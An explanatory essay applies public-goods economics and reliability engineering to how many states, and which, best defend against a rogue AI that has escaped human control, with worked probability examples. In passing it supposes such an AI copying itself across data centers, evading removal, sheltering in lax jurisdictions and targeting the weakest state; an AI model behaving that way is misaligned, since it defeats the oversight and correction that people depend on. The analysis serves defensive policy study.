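# Weakest-link and best-shot structures in collective defense against rogue AI

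## What do "weakest link" and "best shot" mean in a defense against rogue AI?

"Weakest link" and "best shot" are terms from the economics of public goods for two ways that the efforts of several parties combine to protect them all. Under a weakest-link structure, the smallest effort sets the level of protection for everyone, and under a best-shot structure, the largest effort does. The distinction matters for states facing an AI system outside human control because a world of many independent states may contain more places where the AI can survive, more chances that somebody stops it, or both.

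A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it (non-excludability), and one party's use does not leave less for others (non-rivalry). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world-scale war as international examples. Ocean fish stocks are not a public good, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the others. Satellite networks are not one either, because the operator can shut out anyone who does not pay. Freedom from a rogue AI is a public good, because a state that took no part in removing the AI is as free of it afterwards as the states that did the work. States therefore have some reason to free ride, that is, to leave the work to others while enjoying the benefit.

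A rogue AI here means an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists rogue AIs as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, AI races and organizational risks, and locates their cause in the AI itself. The paper says they might arise through proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for the goal its designers had in mind, or through goal drift, in which a system's goals change over time. An AI that a terrorist uses to create a pathogen is not rogue under this definition, because it does what its user wants.

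### Dikes, missiles and sums

Economists traditionally took the amount of a public good to be the sum of what everyone contributes. The usual example is cutting greenhouse gases, where a ton of avoided emissions counts the same whoever avoids it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond uses this example in an article on asteroid defense, pointing out that one country's cuts will not suffice if others continue to pollute.

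In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine by other rules. Brooks retells his best-known example, a low-lying island called Anarchia, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dike against the rising sea, and the lowest dike sets the protection of all. If two residents build to nine feet and a third builds to one foot, a two-foot rise floods the whole island, and the extra eight feet on the other two dikes are wasted. Hirshleifer's opposite example is a city under attack by a single missile, with several batteries firing at it. One hit saves the city even if every other battery misses, so only the best shot matters.

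Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a walled city. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' total effort or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter. Unlike the dike story, the paper treats the combined effort as determining the probability that the defense works, so a higher minimum or maximum improves the odds without guaranteeing success.

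Hirshleifer called the rule that turns separate contributions into the amount of a public good that all receive a "social composition function". It is now more commonly called an aggregation technology. Defense economists took up the idea early. Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, devised a test to distinguish best-shot alliances from weakest-link ones and applied it to four alliances, including the Triple Alliance and Triple Entente of 1880–1914. Sandler (2006) lists counterterrorism and curbs on weapon proliferation among the later applications.

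Brooks does not accept that the island illustrates the theory, because a worried resident can build a dike around all of his land, including the inland border with his neighbor. Suppose two people share a square island equally. Each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square, and enclosing one half adds a third side, so full protection costs the worried resident one and a half times as much per foot of height. In return, his safety no longer depends on his neighbor. The neighbor can then use the inland dike for free and need only build along his own coast. Separately the two pay for five sides, while a joint dike around the island would need four, so cooperation still saves money, but a failure to cooperate no longer floods everyone.

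The objection also applies to AI. A state might harden its networks, power stations and other vital systems until an AI running abroad could do it little harm, much like building a dike around its own land. To the extent that this is feasible, the weakest defense abroad does not determine how well the state is protected. A weakest-link account of rogue AI therefore needs the premise that an AI with a refuge in one careless country can hurt people everywhere else.

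### The cases in between

Most real defenses lie somewhere between the minimum and the maximum. A single formula, the power mean, covers the whole range:

G = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states, G is the protection that all of them receive, and r determines how much the low or the high efforts count. G approaches the smallest effort as r falls toward minus infinity, equals the ordinary average at r = 1, and approaches the largest effort as r rises toward infinity. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyze a more general version in which each contributor has its own weight. Their function becomes the power mean when every weight is 1/n.

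Suppose three states make efforts of 9, 9 and 1. For r = −1, the formula averages the reciprocals (1/9, 1/9 and 1) to about 0.41, then inverts that average to get about 2.45. The weak state dominates because its reciprocal is nine times as large as either of the others. For r = 2, the formula averages the squares (81, 81 and 1) to about 54.3, then takes the square root to get about 7.37. Here the weak state's effort barely affects the result. The last two columns of the table show how much G increases with one extra unit of effort, first from the weak state and then from one of the strong ones.

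| r | Structure | G for efforts 9, 9, 1 | Gain if the 1 becomes 2 | Gain if one 9 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toward −∞ | Weakest-link | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | Weaker-link | 2.45 | 1.70 | 0.02 |
| 1 | Average | 6.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Better-shot | 7.37 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| toward +∞ | Best-shot | 9 | 0 | 1 |

A weaker-link good depends most, but not entirely, on the smallest contribution, and a better-shot good depends in the same way on the largest. A coalition with one extra unit of effort should therefore direct it to the member contributing least in the weaker-link case and to a leading contributor in the better-shot case.

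For any negative r, Cornes and Hartley set G to zero if any state contributes nothing. Efforts of 9, 9 and 0 then give no protection, even in the supposedly milder weaker-link case, whereas at r = 2 they give 7.35. A lax jurisdiction is a state that cannot or will not find and remove a rogue AI running on computers in its territory. Anyone who uses a negative r and models such a state's effort as zero has therefore assumed from the start that it ruins the defense.

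Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, offers another way to describe the middle ground, and it lacks this property. The formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and adds them up with weights:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

X is the plain sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In intermediate cases, the weights decline from the smallest contribution to the largest. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, efforts of 9, 9 and 1 give 2.8, and efforts of 9, 9 and 0 still give 1.8. The choice between the two formulas depends on whether an AI with one safe haven is about as dangerous as an AI that can run anywhere, or much less dangerous.

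Hirshleifer published the 1985 note mainly to correct a diagram in the 1983 paper. The diagram gave two contributors' indifference curves, the lines that join outcomes a person finds equally good, the wrong shape for a pure weakest-link good. When A's dike is the lower one, extra height on B's dike is worth nothing to A, so A's curves must be straight lines along which only B's contribution varies. The paper's argument still held after the correction. Hirshleifer remarked that the faulty diagram was a closer fit for the intermediate cases.

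### Six tasks with different structures

Defense against rogue AI covers too many tasks to have a single aggregation technology. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide defense against extinction risks in general into three layers: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it reaches global scale, and being resilient enough to survive it. For a rogue AI, prevention means preventing its release. Response includes at least five further tasks, two of which involve a countermeasure, a technical means of detecting, blocking, disabling or removing the AI. The structures in the table are provisional because each depends on an assumption that technical evidence could overturn.

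| Task | Provisional structure | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing release | Weakest-link, among states that host dangerous systems | One escape is enough | Escaped systems turn out to be too feeble to last |
| Denying it computers | Weaker-link | The laxest state offers a refuge, but the total supply limits what the AI can do there | The AI is harmless below some minimum of computing power |
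| Removing copies | Weakest-link | One surviving copy can spread again | Other states can seal off the place where it survives |
| Discovering a countermeasure | Best-shot | One success can serve everybody | The discoverer keeps it secret, or success needs many partial discoveries |
| Deploying the countermeasure | Weaker-link | Computers without it remain open to the AI | It works from a distance, without the host state's help |
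| Striking the AI's computers | Best-shot | One capable state can destroy a single target | Copies run at many sites |

A capable state here is one that can develop a countermeasure or carry out a strike without help. Its strike resembles Hirshleifer's missile defense only when there is a single target. If copies of the AI run at thirty sites and any one of them can restore the rest, the state must succeed at all thirty, and the least successful strike decides the outcome. The number of targets can thus turn a best-shot task into a weakest-link one, even when the same state carries out every strike.

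Denying computing power to a rogue AI could have a "threshold" structure, in which contributions yield little or nothing until together they reach a certain level. UN DESA (2023), the economic and social department of the United Nations, lists the threshold as an aggregation technology alongside weakest-link and best-shot. A small state with few data centers might shelter a copy of the AI but be unable to supply the hardware the AI needs to do serious damage abroad.

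Discovering a countermeasure looks like the clearest best-shot task, but the discovery is not automatically a public good. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the benefits of AI safety may be open to all while the tools that produce them are not, and that countries may withhold these tools to keep a technological advantage. A secret countermeasure protects other states only if its owner uses it to eliminate the AI entirely.

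The tasks also depend on one another. Discovery and deployment work in series, because a countermeasure protects no one until it is installed. If three states put efforts of 9, 9 and 1 into both tasks, and deployment is set by the strict minimum, discovery reaches 9 but deployment reaches only 1, so the two together can deliver no more than 1. By contrast, success at either prevention or response averts the catastrophe, so a strong response can make up for a failure of prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accordingly find the danger greatest where all three of their layers of defense are weak.

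### One more state

The central puzzle follows from simple arithmetic. Take two states that each make an effort of 9, and add a third. If the newcomer's effort is 1, the minimum drops from 9 to 1 and the maximum stays at 9. If its effort is 12, the minimum stays at 9 and the maximum rises to 12. Whatever the newcomer does, it can never raise the minimum and can never lower the maximum. (The sum and the average part company here. A newcomer at 1 lifts the sum from 18 to 19 and pulls the average down from 9 to 6.33, so the power mean is a poor guide when the number of states changes.)

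Since defense consists of several tasks, a newcomer can have both effects at once. A country may be another weak link because it polices its data centers badly, and also another possible best shot because it has a laboratory that could find the countermeasure everyone else missed. Which effect prevails depends on the probabilities of success and failure at each task, and on whether the states' failures are independent.

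The framework comes from economics, while the evidence on rogue AI, such as whether AI systems can copy themselves to new machines or evade removal, comes from a separate technical literature. No published work appears to combine the two for an AI that is already loose. Blomquist and colleagues come closest, applying three structures to AI safety in general. They treat collaborative safety standards as an aggregate effort, basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction as the weakest link, and breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as the best shot. Their examples concern building and deploying AI safely, and they do not analyze what happens as the number of states grows.

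The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, treats the survival of the species as a global public good, with superintelligence as one of two main threats. In its model, the probability of extinction rises with the world's stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with its stock of defensive capacity, D. The model uses a single D for the whole world and doesn't specify how separate countries' efforts combine to produce it. If D behaves like a minimum, money spent in the best-defended country adds nothing to it, and if D behaves like a maximum, the same is true of money spent in the worst-defended one.

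## Does adding more independent states raise or lower the chance of success?

Every additional state makes it more likely that the world contains a haven, a lax jurisdiction where the AI can survive. It also makes it more likely that somebody finds a countermeasure. If the defense requires both a countermeasure and the absence of havens, the chance of success rises with the first states and then falls. If either one is enough, the chance falls at first and later recovers.

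Both results assume that each state has a fixed probability of being lax and a fixed probability of finding a countermeasure, whatever the others do. But real governments adjust their efforts to one another.

### The two formulas

Reliability engineers calculate the probability that a machine works from the probabilities that its parts work. McGraw-Hill's *Reliability* (2021), a textbook chapter, gives each part the value 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. A series system works only if every part works, so its value is the minimum of the parts' values. A parallel system works if at least one part works, so its value is the maximum. These are the weakest-link and best-shot rules for efforts that either succeed or fail outright.

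The textbook's example of a series system is a car that needs both its engine, which works with probability 0.95, and its transmission, which works with probability 0.99. If the two are independent, the car works with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The textbook's example of a parallel system is a car's front and rear brakes. Each pair works with probability 0.99 and can stop the car alone, so the car can't stop only if both pairs fail, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

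The same steps apply to states. If each of n states is lax with probability p, one state is not lax with probability 1 − p, and all n of them escape laxness with probability

P(no haven) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each state finds a countermeasure with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q. All n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

P(somebody finds a countermeasure) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

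This example uses p = 0.02 and q = 0.10. These inputs and those in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured either probability. Each new state multiplies the chance of no haven by 0.98, so that chance halves about every 34 states. Each state therefore adds less risk than the one before. The first adds 2 percentage points and the fiftieth only about 0.7, because a haven probably exists by then. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) has a formula of the same form, in which each member who defects from a group multiplies the group's chance of survival by a constant.

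The gains on the best-shot side shrink too, because a second discovery is of little use when the first is already enough. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of two parties succeeds as x + y − xy, where x and y are their separate chances and xy is the chance that both succeed. Two states at 0.10 each therefore have a combined chance of 0.19, not 0.20.

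When n is large, a likely countermeasure requires much less of each state than a likely absence of havens. With q = 0.10, 22 states are enough for a 90% chance of a countermeasure. For a 90% chance that none of 195 states (the members of the United Nations and its two observer states) is a haven, each state's probability of being lax can be no higher than about 1 in 1,850.

### A peak and a trough

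Suppose first that the defense needs both. This would be the case if a countermeasure worked only on computers whose government agreed to install it, so that a copy in a lax state would survive the discovery. The chance of success is then the product of the two formulas:

P(success) = (1 − p)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

Now suppose instead that either suffices. Ordinary policing removes the AI if no state is lax, and a countermeasure that works from a distance removes it even if some are. The defense fails only if there is a haven and nobody has a countermeasure:

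P(success) = 1 − [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × (1 − q)ⁿ

In both expressions, laxness and discovery are independent, even within one country, so a lax state is as likely as any other to make the discovery.

| States | No haven | Somebody finds a countermeasure | Success if the defense needs both | Success if either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.943 |
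| 9 | 0.834 | 0.613 | 0.511 | 0.936 |
| 17 | 0.709 | 0.833 | 0.591 | 0.952 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.995 | 0.362 | 0.997 |
| 195 | 0.019 | above 0.999 | 0.019 | above 0.999 |

When the defense needs both to find a countermeasure and to have no haven, the chance of success peaks at 0.59 with 17 states. Each added state cuts the chance of no haven by 2 percent, but raises the chance of finding a countermeasure by less than the one before. One state alone has little chance of finding a countermeasure, and a second nearly doubles it. The seventeenth raises it by 2.3 percent and the eighteenth by 2.0 percent, which is slightly too little to offset the 2 percent cut.

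A little algebra gives the general rule. In the needs-both model, one more state helps only if

(1 − q)ⁿ > p / (p + q − pq)

The left side is the chance that all the existing states have failed to find a countermeasure. On the right, p + q − pq is the chance that the newcomer is lax, makes the discovery, or both. The fraction is the share of those cases in which it is lax. With the example's numbers, the fraction is 0.169, and the left side is 0.185 with 16 existing states and 0.167 with 17.

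The trough in the other curve has a different cause. With one state, success depends almost entirely on that state not being a haven. The first few additional states make a haven more likely but add little chance of discovering the countermeasure, so the chance of success falls, reaching 0.94 at nine states, down from 0.98 with one. By then the chance of a haven is one in six, and success has begun to depend on the countermeasure. Further states make its discovery more likely, and the number of havens matters less and less. Adding a state raises the chance of success once (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that none of the existing states is a haven, has dropped below q / (p + q − pq), which is 0.847 in the example.

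Other inputs move these turning points a long way.

| p | q | Best number of states if the defense needs both | Success at that number | Worst number if either suffices | Success at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 44 | 0.95 | 9 | 0.997 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.15 | 55 | 0.61 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 17 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.75 |

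The number 17 therefore has no significance in itself, but the shape of the curve is more robust. In the needs-both model, a second state helps unless p is at least (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.47 when q is 0.10. For any p above zero in that model, adding enough states drives the chance of success toward zero. In the model where success first dips, the dip is less robust. It disappears when each state has an even chance of finding the countermeasure, and every added state then helps.

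Engineers have found the same peak in systems whose parts can fail in two opposite ways. An electrical component can fail open, blocking current, or fail short, letting current through when it should not. Connecting components in parallel protects against open failures, but a short in any one of them makes the whole set fail. Pham (1992), in *Optimal design of parallel-series systems with competing failure modes*, calculated how many subsystems give the highest average profit when the two kinds of failure have different costs. *Optimisation of parallel systems subject to two modes of failure* (1993) extends the problem to systems that are repaired after each failure.

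### Guards who are also risks

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to security. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding forces to protect nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, could raise the risks they were meant to reduce. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with two extra engines, which is less likely to lose all its power but has twice as many engines that could explode and bring it down. Similarly, an extra guard strengthens a site's defenses but might be working for the attackers.

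In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards but do not establish that it should be small. Sagan had argued in part that guards shirk when they have more colleagues. His model starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective and takes 15 percentage points off every guard for each one added, so the effectiveness of the whole force reaches zero at six guards. Bunn changed only the form of the penalty, multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The force then became far more effective than it ever was in Sagan's model, and its effectiveness later declined only slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness climbed to nearly 100 percent and stayed there well past fifteen guards. Bunn concluded that first principles alone cannot settle how effectiveness changes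 with the number of guards, and that mock attacks on real facilities could supply some of the missing data.

States have no equivalent of those mock attacks, so the same caution applies to the values 0.02 and 0.10 and to the assumption that they stay constant as n grows.

Bunn also noticed that one traitor matters less in a large force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defense is in serious trouble, but a force of twenty could still defend itself after losing one. Similarly, a rogue AI might need refuge in more than one lax state, for instance because a single state has too few computers. The McGraw-Hill chapter covers such cases with "k out of n" systems, which work as long as at least k of their n parts do, like a truck that can run on any four of its eight tires.

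Suppose the defense fails only if three or more states are lax. With p = 0.02 and 50 states, it has a 0.92 chance of avoiding that, compared with 0.36 if a single lax state is enough for failure. If the defense also needs a countermeasure, the number of states that maximizes its chance of success rises from 17 to 36, and that maximum chance rises from 0.59 to 0.94. The effect of adding states therefore depends heavily on how much an AI can do from one or two countries.

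The discovery can also be harder than the best-shot formula assumes. If a countermeasure requires a partial discovery from each of three states, and one haven is still fatal, the chance of success peaks at a larger number of states, 39, but reaches only 0.35. It is also lower for any given number of states.

### Failures that states share

Multiplying the states' probabilities of failure is valid only if one state's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) observe that some program managers expect a redundant component to halve the probability of failure. They object that this requires independent failures, which are rare because the components may bear the same loads or contain the same design error. A spare usually still helps, but less than these managers expect.

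A common-cause failure hits several states at once because they share a flaw. Let c be the probability that a shared flaw defeats every state's search for a countermeasure, and let q be each state's chance when there is no such flaw. Then

P(somebody finds a countermeasure) = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

The term in square brackets can approach 1 but never exceed it, so the chance of success can never exceed 1 − c. If c is 0.20, the chance is 0.796 with fifty states and cannot exceed 0.80 even with a thousand.

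This ceiling does not move the peak in the needs-both model, because it scales the whole curve down proportionally. Success at 17 states falls from 0.59 to 0.47. The ceiling does far more damage when either suffices. With c at 0.20, success starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.92 at nine states, 0.87 at fifty and 0.80 at 195. It never recovers, because a haven becomes nearly certain while the countermeasure remains uncertain. The figures would be the same if discovery were free of common causes but the countermeasure worked only four times out of five. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* has a comparable term for protection that removes only part of the risk.

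Safety engineers usually describe shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give an approximate formula for the average probability that two identical safety devices are both out of action when needed:

P(both out of action) ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

Here λ is the rate at which a device fails without anyone noticing, τ is the time between tests, and β is the beta factor. The first term covers independent failures and the second covers shared ones. With λτ = 0.02 and β = 0.10, the first is about 0.0001 and the second is 0.001, so shared failures account for roughly nine-tenths of the total even though they are a tenth of each device's failures. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the second term stays the same if a designer switches to three devices and requires two to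 work. This is because the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables every device.

The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives β values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for the parts that carry out a shutdown. If a tenth of each state's failures in the example had a common cause, c would be 0.09 and the ceiling 0.91. But those percentages are for industrial equipment, and there appears to be no comparable estimate for states searching for a defense against AI. The share of their failures with a common cause could be much higher. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared design, software, staff and procedures among the things that make separate items vulnerable to one cause. States might all build on the same published research or use the same commercial AI model to search.

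Independence is also hard to establish. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses the risk after something goes wrong at an American reactor. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), operators have often argued that a failure was isolated because the backup equipment had different parts or passed a test afterwards. The NRC does not accept a successful test as proof, since the cause may be poor maintenance or another organizational weakness that affects all the equipment. Sagan, as quoted by Farnam Street, made the general point that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact." Two governments with different detection software would not be independent if both relied on the same mistaken account of how the AI hides.

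Treating routes to success as independent can overstate the chance of success even when only some of them share a component. In the McGraw-Hill chapter, a network of five components offers three routes from start to finish, and some routes have components in common. If each component works with probability 0.9, the network works with probability 0.971. Someone who treated the three routes as independent would get 0.990 and underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of three. Someone could make the same mistake with three national programs that all run on one company's cloud.

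Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared errors. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman distinguishes failures with a common external cause from cascading failures, in which one failure causes the next. Both are possible with a rogue AI. Several states might rely on the same flawed technique, or one state's failed attempt might reveal its method and let the AI prepare for the other states' attempts. In the second case, fifty states would not have fifty independent chances, even if they had worked in complete isolation.

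Dependence has the opposite effect on the weakest-link side. For two states that are each lax with probability 0.02, the chance that neither is lax is 1 − 0.04 plus the chance that both are. If they are independent, both are lax with probability 0.0004, and neither is with probability 0.9604. If they are always lax together, the chance of no haven rises to 0.98, and adding more such states doesn't change it, because either all of them are lax or none is. Complete dependence on both sides makes any number of states equivalent to one. In the needs-both model, success would then be 0.098 at every n, which is much lower than the independent result for 50 states but five times the result for 195.

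Common causes therefore limit the benefit of extra attempts at a countermeasure and, provided each state's own chance of being lax does not change, the harm from extra places for a rogue AI to hide. States can try to keep their research programs diverse, but this costs more. Paté-Cornell and colleagues note that identical parts save the most on design. Similarly, copying one countermeasure program everywhere would save money, but every state would then share its errors.

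### Dividing is different from adding

So far we have assumed that each new state brings its own resources. When a federation breaks into five countries, however, they divide its existing laboratories and add no new ones, so the chance of success has to be calculated differently.

Let a program with resources r find a countermeasure with probability 1 − exp(−kr), where k measures how productive the resources are. The program fails with probability exp(−kr), and each further unit of resources cuts that probability by the same proportion, so returns are constant in this sense. Now divide a fixed budget R equally among n independent programs. Each fails with probability exp(−kR/n), and all of them fail with probability

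exp(−kR/n)ⁿ = exp(−kR)

Dividing a fixed budget R among more states does not change the chance of success. It is 1 − exp(−kR) whether one state spends the whole budget or fifty states share it, equally or unequally. With kR = 2, the chance is 0.865. Adding states that bring their own budgets raises it. If five states each contribute a full R, the total is 5R and the chance of success rises to 0.99995.

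When programs have fixed costs, dividing the budget among more of them lowers the chance of success. Suppose each program must spend a tenth of the total budget R on buildings, administration and basic equipment before it can start the search. One program has 0.9R left and succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−1.8) = 0.835. Five programs have 0.5R left between them, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − exp(−1) = 0.632. Ten programs would spend the whole budget on fixed costs and have nothing left for the search.

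Dividing the effort can still raise the chance of success if some approaches fail however much is spent on them. If each program's approach has a 0.3 chance of being such a dead end, and fixed costs are ignored, a single program succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.865 = 0.61. With five smaller programs pursuing independent approaches, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.73, because the approaches are unlikely to all be dead ends. With fixed costs included, the single program does better, at 0.58 against 0.49. Several programs are therefore better when the main danger is a mistaken approach, and one large program is better when fixed costs are high or the separate programs would all pursue the same approach.

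A similar problem arises on the weakest-link side. *The O ring theory* considers a firm that divides a fixed set of tasks among more workers. Each worker has less to do and is less likely to make a mistake, but there are more workers who might make one, so the net effect on defects is ambiguous. Policing data centers is similar. If the chance of an oversight depended only on the number of data centers, a 0.82 chance that the AI finds no haven would stay the same however many governments shared the work. But each new government may also be lax as a whole, through corruption, civil war or a decision to shelter the AI. If every government adds a risk of about 0.02 this way, the chance of no haven falls from 0.80 with one government to 0.67 with ten.

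A new state can be a weak link merely by having its own laws and some computers, but it adds a best shot only if it brings new resources or a different idea. Dividing the same world into more states can therefore create more havens for rogue AI without improving the odds of a countermeasure.

### Which states are being added

Real states differ in p and q, so the formulas multiply a separate factor for each country, and the countries far from the average have the most effect on the result. Suppose ten states have an average q of 0.10. If all are equal, the probability that at least one finds a countermeasure is 0.65. If one has a q of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, the average is unchanged but the probability rises to 0.92, nearly all of it due to one country. Inequality lowers the chance of avoiding a haven, however. Fifty states with a p of 0.02 each avoid one with probability 0.36.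 If two of them have a p of 0.5 and the other forty-eight have a p of 0, the average is the same but the probability drops to 0.25.

Imagine that only five of 195 states have serious research programs, with a q of 0.30 each, and that each of the rest has a q of 0.0005. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 0.83. Adding the other 190 raises it to 0.85. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that most AI risks may originate from a handful of countries, even though the consequences reach everyone. There might be more countries where an escaped system could hide than countries where dangerous systems originate.

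In Varian's model, people choose how much effort to make, and some find effort more burdensome than others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the group grows. If everyone finds effort equally burdensome and values success equally, the size of the group doesn't affect reliability. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ falls as n grows even when states are identical, because it treats each state's laxness as random. A government confident that all states were alike and chose their policies deliberately would have less reason to worry about adding more of them.

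Which state joins therefore matters more than how many there are. In the needs-both model, adding a state that can never be lax cannot lower the chance of success, and adding one that can never find a countermeasure cannot raise it. For any other state, the rule given earlier applies, with the newcomer's own p and q on the right side. Lax states would matter even more if the AI searched for the weakest state. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) finds that a defender who must protect every target needs resources in proportion to the number of targets, even when all are equally exposed and the attacker picks one at random. Neither formula accounts for a state that strikes by mistake, which would be another drawback of adding capable states.

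The peak and the trough also depend on assuming that the possible havens and the searchers are the same states, which need not be true. Suppose 20 states have enough computers to shelter the AI and 5 are searching for a countermeasure. A defense that requires all 20 to deny it shelter and at least one searcher to succeed then works with probability 0.27. If 15 more of the same 20 states start searching, the probability rises to 0.59. If 30 more possible havens are added instead, with no new searchers, it falls from 0.27 to 0.15.

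Additional states give a rogue AI more places to survive only if they are separate jurisdictions with enough computers to sustain it, each with its own chance of being lax. They add chances to stop it only if they bring additional resources or approaches that don't share the others' flaws, and if whoever succeeds lets the result protect everyone. A country that joins a defensive coalition was usually a possible refuge already, so its membership creates no new refuge and may bring a new research program. In this sense, more states can only help. But a country that builds its first large data centers adds a possible refuge and perhaps no researchers.

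## Do states have reason to do their part under each structure?

In a weakest-link task, a state has reason to do its part if it trusts all the others to do theirs. In a best-shot task, it has reason to act only if it doubts that any other state will. Having more states can weaken the incentive to act in both cases, because it is less likely that all of them will comply and more likely that another state will step in.

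The fixed probabilities of laxness and discovery used so far leave out these expectations about others. Game theorists account for these expectations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. There may be several equilibria, and one may be worse than another for everybody.

### Trust in a weakest-link task

Suppose states police their data centers to deny a rogue AI a refuge, and the lowest effort among the other states is 4. A state that makes an effort of 7 wastes three units. If it makes an effort of 3, it saves one unit but lowers everyone's protection, including its own. As long as the protection is worth the effort, its best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others. Cornes and Hartley prove that every common level of effort from zero up to the level the least willing state would choose for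 everyone is therefore an equilibrium. All the states prefer the higher levels, but the structure of the game doesn't guarantee that they reach them.

Under a weakest-link structure, the obstacle to a state doing its part is doubt about whether the others will do theirs. Free riding is not a problem, because a state that leaves the work to others destroys the protection it hoped to enjoy. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which two players each receive a benefit of 2 if both contribute, at a cost of 1 each. If both contribute, each gains 1. If only one does, that player loses 1, and if neither does, both get 0. "Both contribute" and "neither contributes" are both equilibria. A player who is unsure of the other should contribute only if the probability that the other will contribute is at least 0.5.

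The same reasoning extends to n states. Let b be the benefit of success to each state and c the cost of its effort, and suppose each of the other n − 1 states complies independently with probability p. Effort pays only if pⁿ⁻¹ × b is at least c, which means

p ≥ (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

If the effort costs half the benefit (c/b = 0.5), p must be at least 0.5 for two states, 0.926 for ten and 0.996 for 195. A government that considered each of the 194 others 99 percent likely to comply would have no reason to make the effort, since the chance that all of them comply would be only 0.14. Even if the effort cost a hundredth of the benefit, p would have to be at least 0.977 for 195 states.

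Because of this, the earlier formula seems to overstate the chance of avoiding a haven. If each state is lax with probability 0.02 and c/b is 0.5, effort is worthwhile in a group of 35 states but not in a group of 36. Beyond that size, even careful governments have reason to give up, so the probability of laxness rises above 0.02.

The calculation assumes, however, that policing its own data centers does a state no good unless every other state does the same. In practice, a government might want to keep a rogue AI off its territory regardless, for example because the AI would interfere with local computers first. If that local benefit alone outweighs the burden of policing, the state has reason to do it whatever the others do. The coordination problem therefore applies only to effort beyond what each state would make for its own sake.

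Governments may also be unsure of one another's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) consider countries that each try to keep a common enemy from acquiring advanced weapons, knowing that the enemy will go to the least guarded source. Each country knows only its own cost of effort. A low-cost country holds back because a high-cost country's lower effort will probably determine everyone's security anyway, and this caution lowers the effort that others expect.

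In one of Barbieri and Malueg's examples, protection declines quickly as the number of countries grows. Costs lie between 0 and 1 and average one-sixth, with most close to zero. A country that could set the level of protection for all would choose 0.83 on average. In the best equilibrium, the expected level is 0.67 with two countries, 0.17 with five and zero with six. If the five countries could learn one another's exact costs, the expected level would be 0.50. Barbieri and Malueg find that countries have reason to report their costs truthfully if they can report them exactly. If security concerns limit them to reporting whether their situation is favorable, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

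### Waiting for a volunteer

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the corresponding problem for best-shot tasks. It analyzes a group in which one volunteer is enough to produce a benefit for everybody. Each member would rather act than see nobody act, but would prefer that somebody else did it. If everyone waits, nobody gets the benefit.

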